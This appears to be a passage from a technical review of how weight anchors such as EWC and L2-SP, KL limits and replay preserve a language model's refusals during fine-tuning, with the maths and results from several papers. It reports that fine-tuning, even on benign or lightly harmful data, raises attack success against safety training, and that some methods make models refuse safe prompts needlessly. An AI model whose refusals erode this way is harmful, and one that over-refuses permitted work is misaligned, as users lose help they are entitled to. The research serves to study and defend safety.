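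The argument does work against limits that cover only some of the weights. Peng and colleagues, for example, record the activations $X$ that reach one feed-forward matrix in each layer when the aligned model refuses harmful prompts, and project the updates to that matrix so that $\Delta W X\approx 0$. If the attention weights are free to change, the same prompts later produce different activations, and the projection no longer protects the output. Their method also penalises changes in selected activations on harmful prompts, which addresses this weakness.

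Peng and colleagues also argue that limiting activations alone is not enough, and on this point they are right. Such a limit applies to a sample of prompts and doesn't restrict $\Delta W$ in directions that the sample doesn't contain. For a prompt outside the sample with activation $h'$, the change $\Delta W\,h'$ can therefore be arbitrarily large.

### One function at many distances

Rescaling ReLU layers, which changes the weights but not the function, also makes a distance hard to interpret. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers,

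$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx),\qquad a=b=1 .$$

Changing the weights from $a=1$ and $b=1$ to $a=0.1$ and $b=10$ moves them a distance of 9.04, yet the network computes the same function. Changing only $a$, from 1 to 0, moves the weights a distance of 1 and makes every output zero.

A large distance from the reference is therefore not evidence of changed behaviour. The same radius can also allow different changes in output in networks that compute the same function. Within 0.1 of the original weights, the output can change by no more than about 15%, but within 0.1 of the rescaled weights, $a$ can fall to zero or double, and so can the output. Someone who quotes a radius has to state which network it applies to, and preferably how sensitive that network's outputs are to changes in its weights.

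### A rule for small changes

Fisher information measures that sensitivity. Let $p_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of output $y$ for some prompt and $p_\Delta(y)$ the probability after the weights change by $\Delta$. The KL divergence from old to new is the average of $\log p_0-\log p_\Delta$ over outputs drawn from the old model. Expanding $\log p_\Delta$ to second order gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx-\Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb E[\nabla\log p_0]-\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb E[\nabla^2\log p_0]\,\Delta .$$

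The first term is zero, because

$$\mathbb E[\nabla\log p_0]=\sum_y\nabla p_0(y)=\nabla 1=0 .$$

For the second term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives

$$\nabla^2\log p_0=\frac{\nabla^2p_0}{p_0}-(\nabla\log p_0)(\nabla\log p_0)^{\top}.$$

The average of $\nabla^2p_0/p_0$ is also zero, since the probabilities still sum to one. What remains is minus the Fisher matrix $F=\mathbb E[(\nabla\log p_0)(\nabla\log p_0)^{\top}]$, so

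$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta .$$

Suppose the weights move a distance of 0.01. Along a direction with a Fisher value of 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.05 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), roughly the same as when the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Along a direction with a Fisher value of 0.001, it is about 0.00000005 nats. The weights move the same distance in both cases, but the change in behaviour, measured by KL divergence, differs by a factor of a million.

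Measured sensitivities are also very unequal. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, scored the entries of LoRA's $B$ matrices by their gradients in language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The top 0.05% of entries held 8 to 15% of the squared gradient, 160 to 300 times the share expected from a random selection of the same size. The scores measure sensitivity for the task being trained, not for an old behaviour, so they support only the general pattern of unequal sensitivity.

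#### Why this favours elastic weight consolidation

EWC's penalty, $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_iF_i\delta_i^2$, is $\lambda$ times the local estimate of the KL divergence, computed using only the diagonal of $F$. By the penalised-loss argument, the estimated divergence is therefore at most $L(\theta_0)/\lambda$. With a starting loss of 2, an anchor strength of $\lambda=40$ keeps the estimate at or below 0.05 nats.

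L2-SP penalises movement equally in every direction, so a guarantee has to assume that all the movement happens in the most sensitive one. If the largest Fisher value is 1,000, keeping the estimated divergence below 0.05 nats requires a radius of 0.01. The penalised-loss limit gives this radius at $\lambda=40{,}000$. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.001 could move by 10 before it caused the same divergence, but L2-SP holds it to 0.01 as well. When the Fisher estimate is good, EWC can therefore protect the same behaviour while letting less sensitive weights move much further.

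#### Where the rule fails

The rule holds only for small steps, as the calculation with a single refusal weight showed.

Weights in different layers also multiply each other, which a quadratic formula around one point does not capture. LoRA is an extreme case. As Sehanobish and Lovering point out, changes to $A$ have no effect on the output while $B$ is zero, so the Fisher value of every entry of $A$ is zero at the start of training. Suppose the product of one entry from each matrix, $b=0$ and $a=1$, is added to the log-odds of a 50–50 choice. If $b$ rises to 0.1 and $a$ to 10, the log-odds change by 1 and the true divergence is 0.12 nats. The Fisher estimate is 0.00125 nats, about a hundred times too small. An EWC penalty with importance weights from the start of training would not restrict the growth of $a$ at all.

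Dhawan and colleagues found in several examples that even the exact second-order approximation, without the diagonal shortcut, could retain old tasks poorly. They propose an approximation that linearises only the activation functions and so keeps the products between layers. It requires the mean and covariance of the old data and a record of how often each unit is active. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier methods that, like EWC, store no training examples.

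Dropping the off-diagonal entries of $F$ adds a further error. Since $|F_{ij}|\le\sqrt{F_iF_j}$, the full expression can exceed the diagonal one by a factor of up to $n$, the number of weights:

$$\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\le\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{F_i}\,|\Delta_i|\Big)^2\le n\sum_iF_i\Delta_i^2 .$$

The earlier example of 100 weights that act only through their sum reaches this factor exactly. For a network of 7 billion weights, the diagonal alone gives no useful guarantee, although the real error is probably much smaller.

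Finally, $F$ is an average over the inputs that the developer used to estimate it. If a weight has a Fisher value of 1,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. Moving the weight by 0.01 then gives an estimated divergence of 0.000005 nats, while the divergence on that prompt is 0.05 nats. If the sample doesn't contain that prompt, the estimate is zero. A layer-product bound is far too loose to be useful, but it does cover rare prompts, because it holds for every input of a given size.

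### Measured distance and measured behaviour

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) made an early comparison of the two kinds of distance in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. During training, they recorded how far the network's weights moved and how much its output probabilities changed on a fixed set of images.

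Early in training, a given change in the weights produced a relatively large change in the outputs. The ratio of output change to weight change fell as training continued and settled at about the time the test error stopped improving. For most of training, larger weight changes between one pass through the data and the next tended to accompany smaller changes in the outputs. Distance from the starting weights, which an anchor controls, had a clear positive relationship with function-space distance, but the slope changed during training. This was a small network that started from random weights, so the particular slopes are weak evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

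Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, provide newer evidence from a language model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of it to write programs. The first copy earned its reward if a program passed the small tests, and the second only if it passed all of them. The first copy wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory.

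The squared difference between the two copies' weights was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63. Zheng and colleagues then built hybrids by moving layers from one copy into the other. In the table, the share of distance is the square root of the layers' approximate share of the squared difference.

| Layers exchanged | Approximate share of the distance between the copies | Share of the behavioural difference |
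|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 50% | Almost none |
| 48 to 63 | 50% | Almost none |
| 24 to 31 | 35% | About half |
| 16 to 47 | 71% | All, or slightly more |

A smaller weight change in the middle of the network thus affected this behaviour much more than a larger one at either end. The experiment compares two trained models with each other rather than with a pretrained reference, and it tests only one behaviour, so the outer layers may matter for others. Still, it is direct evidence that weight changes spread evenly across the network need not affect behaviour evenly.

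Distance was more informative about behaviour when the weights moved in one fixed direction. Zheng and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the lenient copy to the strict one, and resource-limit failures fell smoothly and kept falling beyond the strict copy. A measured distance is therefore more useful to a developer who also knows the direction of the change.

### When training turns toward a sensitive direction

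Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that it is not enough for a developer to check, before training, that the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the directions that matter for refusals, because the training path can bend towards those directions.

Their theorem uses the Fisher matrix $F$ of an old behaviour at the reference weights. Let $P$ be the projection onto its most sensitive directions, $g$ the fine-tuning gradient at the start, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. They assume three things:

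1. A small number of directions hold nearly all of the Fisher information.
2. The initial gradient barely touches those directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes toward them, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

They also assume that the starting model is already optimal for the old behaviour, although an appendix weakens this to a local condition. Training is gradient flow with no anchor. Since $\dot\theta=-\nabla L$, differentiating again gives an initial acceleration of $Hg$, and the displacement is

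$$\delta(t)=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

Projecting onto the sensitive directions nearly removes the first term but leaves the second. The sensitivity-weighted displacement is therefore at least $\tfrac\gamma2t^2$, minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon t$ and another of order $t^3$. Substituting this bound into the local rule gives a loss of old behaviour of about $\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4$, which Springer and colleagues call a quartic scaling law.

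Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let $u$ be useful for the new task and $s$ be sensitive for the old one, let both start at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac12us+\tfrac12s^2 .$$

At the start the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so only $u$ changes at first. As $u$ grows, the term $\tfrac12us$ makes $s$ decrease, with $s\approx-t^2/4$ early in training. Training ends with $u=1.33$ and $s=-0.67$.

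The drift result is sound, but the step from it to the quartic law has a gap. The local rule has an error proportional to the cube of the displacement, and the displacement grows like $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$. At small $t$ this is larger than $t^4$, and the published proof doesn't rule out the error cancelling the predicted loss. The law may be repairable when the initial gradient has no component along the sensitive directions. A cubic term along a harmless direction would make the divergence negative on one side, which is impossible, so that term must be zero. But other terms of order $t^4$ would remain, and they could add to the predicted loss or offset it.

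#### The experiments

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small open language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check the first assumption, they compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers and estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe completions. A few eigenvalues dominated. But if each completion contributes one gradient, a Fisher matrix estimated this way has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any network, so part of this concentration comes from the sample size.

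They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had another model rate the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. For each fine-tuned model they also computed an overlap score, $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, which is the local rule without its factor of one half.

| Training data | Qwen, full fine-tuning | LLaMA, full fine-tuning | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
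| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for harmful answers and for bad medical and financial advice, and substantially lower for the benign datasets. The score did not single out a set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen for their tendency to break safety, which raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. It also matched harm poorly for the mathematics problems, which were among the benign datasets but made Qwen nearly as harmful as the medical advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm. The score grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a high score can reflect a longer move rather than a more sensitive direction.

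The experiments didn't measure the curvature coupling $\gamma$ or how harm grew over training time, so they test the local rule more than the theorem. Springer and colleagues describe degradation as unavoidable and state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA ended at 1.10, about the same as the original 1.11.

#### What an anchor would change

An anchor has no gradient at the reference weights, so it leaves the initial direction $g$ unchanged. L2-SP adds $\lambda$ to every curvature, which changes the initial acceleration from $Hg$ to $Hg+\lambda g$. Because $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions, this barely changes the acceleration toward them. EWC adds $\lambda Fg$, which is also close to zero in those directions. In the two-weight example, $s$ begins as $-t^2/4$ at every anchor strength. An anchor therefore does not prevent the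 turn that Springer and colleagues describe.

It does limit how far the turn goes. Suppose the Fisher value is 1 for $s$ and 0 for $u$, and training runs until it converges.

| Penalty | Final $u$ | Final $s$ | Estimated divergence | Share of the possible fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.22 nats | 100% |
| L2-SP, $\lambda=1$ | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.009 nats | 63% |
| EWC, $\lambda=3$ | 1.07 | −0.13 | 0.009 nats | 84% |

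Both anchors reduce the movement of the sensitive weight by a factor of five, but EWC sacrifices less performance on the new task. A hard limit on the radius would also cap $s$. The theorem gives a lower bound on short-term drift without an anchor, so it does not contradict an upper bound on long-term drift with one.

These caps depend on the conditions already discussed. An anchor that needs 10 million steps to act will not stop a change that happens within 3,000. EWC's cap also relies on a Fisher matrix $F$ computed at the reference weights, but Springer and colleagues point out that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. Re-estimating $F$ during training would help if the developer still has examples of the old behaviour.

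### What a limit on outputs allows

These difficulties all concern the step from weights to outputs. A developer can skip that step by directly limiting the KL divergence between the output distributions of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Researchers also use the measured divergence to predict forgetting in experiments, but some consequences of the limit can be proved without experiments.

Take any event, such as a response that contains working malware, with probability $p$ in the old model and $q$ in the new one. Merging all responses into "event" and "no event" can't increase the divergence, so the two-outcome divergence between $p$ and $q$ is no larger than the full one. Now define

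$$h(q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}-2(p-q)^2 .$$

This is zero at $q=p$, and its derivative is

$$h'(q)=(q-p)\left[\frac1{q(1-q)}-4\right].$$

Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds ¼, the bracket is never negative. So $h$ falls until $q=p$ and rises afterwards, which means that it is never below zero. The result is Pinsker's inequality:

$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.05 nats can therefore change the probability of any event on that prompt by at most 16 percentage points, even if nobody thought to test for that event.

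For rare and serious behaviour, 16 points is hardly reassuring. The exact two-outcome formula gives tighter limits, but they still leave room for new behaviour:

| Probability in the old model | Highest probability in the new model at 0.05 nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 65% |

In the first row, the divergence is $\ln\frac1{1-q}$, which is 0.051 nats for $q=0.05$. A model that never did something can therefore start doing it in about one of every 20 responses to that prompt while the divergence stays at about 0.05 nats.

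The table averages the divergence over the old model's responses, which rarely or never include the new behaviour. Limiting the average over the new model's responses instead is better at preventing new behaviour, because that divergence is infinite if the new model does anything the old one never did. If the old probability was one in a million, a limit of 0.05 nats in this direction allows at most about 0.64%, compared with 4.9% when averaging over the old model's responses. But this direction is worse at preserving old behaviour, because the same limit allows a behaviour with a probability of 4.9% to disappear entirely.

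Developers also have to state whether the limit applies to a whole response or to each token (a word or word fragment). The divergence of a response is the sum of the average divergences of its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response can reach 10 nats, which is enough for a behaviour that never occurred before to occur in 99.995% of responses. Keeping the whole response within 0.05 nats requires an average of 0.00025 nats per token.

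Averages over prompts weaken the guarantee in the same way. If the average over all prompts is 0.05 nats, the average on a type of request that makes up one prompt in a thousand could be as high as 50 nats. Guaranteeing 0.05 nats on that type would require an overall average of at most 0.00005 nats. In Zheng and colleagues' programming experiment, the overall solve rate was nearly flat over a wide stretch of the line through the two models, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solvable at only some of the points tested. With ten attempts per problem, chance explains part of this variation, but the models still differed in which problems they could solve, even where their average solve rates were nearly the same.

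Training can also directly penalise changes in the network's outputs. Benjamin and colleagues stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, together with the network's old outputs, and penalised departures from those outputs. Over eight permuted-digit tasks, the network forgot less than it did with EWC or with ordinary retraining on the same stored examples. The method did not do better than synaptic intelligence, which, like EWC, weights each parameter by its importance. The comparison may somewhat favour their method, because they tuned its coefficient by grid search but took the settings for EWC and synaptic intelligence from earlier publications.

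They found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the average output distance to within a few percent. That accuracy doesn't extend to rare cases. A random sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no example of a request type that occurs once in a thousand prompts, so a developer who cares about such a type has to add examples of it to the test set.

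## Checking the claim against experiments on retained behaviour

The most direct test of an anchor is to fine-tune the same model with and without it, then send harmful requests to both versions. Alssum and colleagues did this with EWC. They started from LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and trained it on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned this aligned model with LoRA on one of three kinds of harmless data: school mathematics problems, film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or Python programming tasks. To measure the attack success rate, they had a separate model judge the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests from three public test sets.

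| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: solved | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Matching hidden states | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Replaying safety examples and outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

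EWC lowered the attack success rate on all three tasks, but after mathematics training the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. After code training it complied with few of them, but it solved only about 14 of the 164 programming problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning.

### Was the anchor strength the problem?

The anchor looks too strong on code and too weak on mathematics, where the model learned almost as much as without it and lost many of its refusals. A larger $\lambda$ might have kept more refusals on mathematics, and a smaller one might have allowed more learning on code. Alssum and colleagues report neither the value of $\lambda$ nor any search over values, and they kept the training settings the same across tasks and models, so their results show how one setting of EWC performed.

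The code result is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the aligned model's score on the programming problems before fine-tuning. If the model already solved about 8.5% of them, EWC prevented learning, and leaving the model untouched would have preserved its refusals at least as well. A fair comparison would plot the attack success rate against the task score for several values of $\lambda$, and do the same for plain fine-tuning stopped at different points.

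LoRA may also have weakened the anchor. If EWC's importance weights were computed from a newly initialised adapter, they were zero for every entry of $A$.

A frozen weight behaves as if its anchor strength were infinite, so freezing gives some idea of what a much stronger anchor could achieve. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the weights that mattered most for safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the others on a new task. They then tested the model with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, with lower scores being safer.

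| Weights frozen during fine-tuning | Average score over the four attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8 |
| 10% | 34.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 |
| 50% | 18.4 |
| 10%, after a change of coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing half the weights helped, but the other half could still change the model's safety behaviour. Freezing only 10% worked better after Kim and colleagues rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates. They recorded the activations entering each matrix $W$ on safety examples, found the main directions $U$ in which those activations vary, and trained the entries of $WU$ instead of $W$. Freezing one entry of $WU$ holds one linear combination of the original weights constant.

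Using suitable coordinates addresses the weakness of EWC's diagonal approximation, because a sum of many weights becomes a single entry that training can hold fixed. The result suggests that choosing the right directions can matter more than making the anchor stronger or broader. However, the comparison doesn't match the models on new-task scores, so some of the difference may reflect how much each one learned.

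### Constraining what the model computes

The two most effective methods in the table from Alssum and colleagues penalise changes in what the network computes rather than changes in its weights. For each of the user's training examples, the first method penalises the squared difference between the model's last hidden state, from which it calculates its next-word probabilities, and that of the aligned model.

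This method uses no safety examples during fine-tuning, yet the model's attack success rate after mathematics training was only 2.7%. The result is surprising because the mathematics problems have nothing to do with refusals. One possible explanation is that plain fine-tuning changed the model broadly, and preventing that change on mathematics inputs also prevented it elsewhere, although no theorem guarantees this.

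Some of the figures are also doubtful. For hidden-state matching, Alssum and colleagues report identical attack success rates on harmless data and on data containing some harmful examples, for all three tasks. A copying error is a likely explanation. A separate comparison gives 2.8% for harmless mathematics data, so the harmless-data figure for that task is probably about right. When harmful examples made up a larger share of the mathematics data, hidden-state matching no longer protected the model, and attack success rates exceeded 55%, compared with less than 5% for replay.

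Replay penalises changes from the aligned model's raw output scores on stored examples, much as Benjamin and colleagues did with digits. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples for the mathematics and sentiment tasks and 500 for code. Another method removed any part of the gradient that would increase the loss on stored examples. After fine-tuning on harmless code data with this method, the model had an attack success rate of 0.4% and solved 20.7% of the problems, the same share as with plain fine-tuning. The method therefore preserved refusals on this task without EWC's large loss of performance.

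EWC also uses safety examples, but only once, to calculate the importance weights. Replay tests the model on stored examples throughout training and corrects changes in its outputs. In this case, the correction carried over to harmful requests from other datasets.

The differences in mathematics scores are less certain than those in refusals. The test had 500 problems, so the gap between 24.8% for plain fine-tuning and 20.4% for hidden-state matching could plausibly be due to chance. On Mistral-7B, however, hidden-state matching reduced the share of problems solved from 49.8% to 36.6%, which is too large a drop to dismiss as chance. Alssum and colleagues report no EWC results for Mistral-7B or for Gemma-2B, the third model they tested. LLaMA2-7B is more than three years old, and they did its refusal training themselves rather than using a current developer's full process, so the percentages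 are a poor guide to what a current model would lose.

### Lisa and needless refusals

Alssum and colleagues also tested Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the user's data. After training on harmless mathematics data, the model had an attack success rate of 0% and solved 19.6% of the problems. When the user's data included some harmful examples, the attack success rate was 1.8% on mathematics, 6.6% on sentiment and 1.2% on code, compared with 76.7% to 86.9% for plain fine-tuning on the same data.

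A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, so the experiments also included safe prompts that look harmful. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused after training on data containing harmful examples.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| Replaying safety examples and outputs | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
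| Matching hidden states | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

These prompts are deliberately difficult, so Lisa would probably refuse far fewer ordinary requests. But a needless refusal is still a change in behaviour if the aligned model would have answered. Alssum and colleagues don't give the aligned model's own refusal rate on these prompts, so the table doesn't show how many refusals Lisa preserved and how many it added. The researchers suggest that Lisa and replay refuse more because both continue to train on safety examples.

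The experiments did not include Lisa without its squared-distance penalty, so they cannot show how much the penalty contributes. The closest comparison is with a method that mixes safety examples into the user's data and has no penalty of this kind. That method's attack success rates were 5.8% on mathematics, 6.4% on sentiment and 7.2% on code. Lisa's rates were lower on mathematics and code and about the same on sentiment. Lisa also trains in alternating phases, so its advantage may come from the schedule, the penalty or both.

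Reducing the number of safety examples from 250 to 50 had only a modest effect. On mathematics, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.1% with Lisa and from 2.3% to 3.5% with replay, which has no distance penalty. This suggests that a small amount of corrective data can provide most of the protection without any limit on the weights. Lisa's results on other models were mixed. Its attack success rate on mathematics was 19.5% with Mistral-7B and 0.6% with Gemma-2B, but Gemma-2B solved 21.0% of the problems, compared with 30.4% after plain fine-tuning.

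### EWC in robot navigation

EWC gave better results in a robot-navigation system that had to learn two behaviours in succession. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's path from camera images and a goal. They first taught it to leave more room around people than around objects. For this, they made matched pairs of scenes by replacing pedestrians in recorded images with objects such as bins and bollards. They then taught it to slow down or stop before a likely collision.

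During the second stage, EWC pulled the trainable weights toward their values at the end of the first stage. Wang and colleagues calculated the importance weights from frames in which no collision was near. In the table, a near-collision means the planned path comes within 0.6 metres of an obstacle. The test contained 4,902 frames.

| Training | Near-collision frames | Accuracy on person–object pairs |
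|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96% |
| Second stage, no protection | 1,593 | 74% |
| With EWC based on safe frames | 671 | 87% |
| Also freezing a middle layer's weights | 374 | 84% |
| Also using EWC based on the person–object pairs | 334 | 93% |

The last two rows support the view that EWC protects what its examples represent. Importance weights based on the person–object pairs raised accuracy on those pairs from 84% to 93%, with no increase in near-collisions. Wang and colleagues also checked the 2,442 frames that were safe with the original model. After training with the full method, 3.6% of them (about 88) became near-collisions, compared with 25% (about 610) without EWC.

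Anchors rarely improve the new task as much as this one did. Safe-frame EWC more than halved the near-collisions that the second stage was meant to reduce. This is partly because the old and new tasks overlap, since preserving a good path in a safe frame also prevents a near-collision there. A model fine-tuned on tax questions gets no comparable improvement on them from continuing to refuse malware requests.

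The unprotected run is also a weak baseline for collisions. The system has an extra connection that sends middle-layer features to the path planner. Standard LoRA training without this connection or EWC produced only 326 near-collisions, although accuracy on the pairs fell to 41%. Wang and colleagues give neither the value of $\lambda$ nor results for a range of values, so their study does not show how much the benefit depends on anchor strength.

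Most of the evaluation used recorded frames, so a bad path in one frame could not change what the camera saw in the next. The finished system also ran on a walking robot and had no collisions in the logged trials. Those trials compared it with the original model but not with a version trained without EWC, so the evidence for the anchor itself comes from the recorded frames.

### Which measurement predicts forgetting?

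If a weight radius were a good proxy for retained behaviour, models that moved farther from their pretrained weights would usually forget more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this and several alternatives in *RL's Razor*. They used a small network to make hundreds of training runs practical. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at many learning rates, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

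The digit task accepts many solutions, because any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Suppose the network initially gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16, or 0.8 in total. Training can make every answer correct by raising each even label to 0.2, or by always choosing "0". The KL divergence from the starting distribution, averaged over the new outputs, is $\ln(0.2/0.16)=0.22$ nats in the first case and $\ln(1/0.16)=1.83$ nats in the second. The second solution therefore changes the network's outputs much more for the same accuracy.

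Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to predict the amount of forgetting from each measurement. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. The last column gives the typical prediction error implied by $R^2$ if forgetting had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Measurement | $R^2$ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the old outputs | 0.96 | 2.0 points |
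| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the new outputs | 0.93 | 2.6 points |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 | 6.5 points |
| Weight change, largest stretching factor | 0.58 | 6.5 points |
| Change in activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 | 6.7 points |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 | 8.1 points |

Some networks moved far from their pretrained weights and forgot little, while others forgot despite small movements. The Fisher-weighted distance, which EWC penalises, predicted forgetting no better than a measure that used no information about the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it with inputs from the old task, so a lack of relevant data does not explain its weak performance.

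The KL divergence that predicted forgetting so well was measured on the digits, not on the clothing pictures. A developer can therefore measure it without knowing every earlier ability of the model. This agrees with the finding by Alssum and colleagues that limiting changes to hidden states on mathematics examples appeared to preserve refusals. The link between divergence and forgetting is still only empirical, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism behind it.

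They also tested whether reducing the divergence reduced forgetting. They trained the network on supervised labels chosen to solve the new task while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original ones. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which had caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed the target outputs deliberately.

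The pattern was weaker in language models. With Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, $R^2$ was 0.71, which would leave an error of 5.4 points on the scale used in the table. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. None of the benchmarks tested refusals. They varied the hyperparameters widely and compared training methods at equal new-task performance, which is fairer than comparing a single run of each method. Their comparison of KL divergence with weight change covers only the small network.

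None of these runs used an anchor. They show that distance is a poor way to compare models trained by different methods, but they don't test what happens when a developer increases $\lambda$ within one method. Weight distance and output change may well both fall in that case. Shenfeld and colleagues tried ordinary weight decay in the language models and saw no significant effect. This is unsurprising, since even at their highest learning rate, $9\times10^{-5}$, decoupled decay of 0.1 needs more than 100,000 steps to act.

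Their work also showed that counting changed weights can be misleading. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small subset of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result in their own setting to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight leaves it unchanged after rounding. When they repeated the training with more precise numbers, weights changed throughout the network and performance was the same. Rounding could erase an anchor's small pull in the same way if the training script keeps no higher-precision copy of the weights.

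Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) provide a partial counterexample to the KL result in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their tests of retained behaviour included two safety datasets. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their setting.

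Chen and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with and without an explicit KL penalty. The penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. There was often little forgetting for it to prevent. For example, after reinforcement learning on general knowledge, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on other tasks rose by 0.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 38.5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty would be useless in supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to training on responses the model generates as it learns. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data.

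### Steps of equal length

Moving the weights by the same distance can also have different effects within a single training run. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied this in three language models with 135 to 600 million parameters. They trained each model to classify the sentiment of short texts, then to classify news articles by topic. At selected points, they compared the normal Adam step with a step of the same length taken after deleting Adam's running average of earlier gradients.

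In one run, the normal step raised the loss on sentiment by 0.080 nats, while an equally long alternative lowered it by 0.036. In another run, the normal step lowered the loss more than the alternative did, by 0.038 nats compared with 0.012. A limit on step length would have treated the two steps alike. Over whole runs, the stored gradients tended to make the model forget, and the current gradient tended to counteract this. Most of the harm came from gradients at least five steps old.

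They also separated two ways of losing an old answer. If $S$ is the set of permitted answers, here "positive" and "negative", then

$$-\ln p(y)=-\ln p(y\mid S)-\ln p(S).$$

The first term on the right measures confusion between the permitted answers, and the second grows when the model stops giving either of them. Ruscio and colleagues call the second term "leakage", but it is unrelated to leakage in adaptive control. Suppose training lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.72 to 0.08 and that of the wrong answer from 0.18 to 0.01. The correct answer's share of their combined probability rises from 80% to 89%, but the model now gives neither answer 91% of the time.

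The total probability of the old answers also fell in all 18 runs, although the models got better at distinguishing between those answers in 16 of them. In three runs of Pythia-410M, the model's most likely word was never the correct old answer, yet the correct answer outranked the wrong one in 63%, 78% and 81% of cases. A multiple-choice test would therefore have missed most of the change. Similarly, a test of whether a model still ranks a refusal above a harmful response could miss that the model no longer produces refusals on its own.

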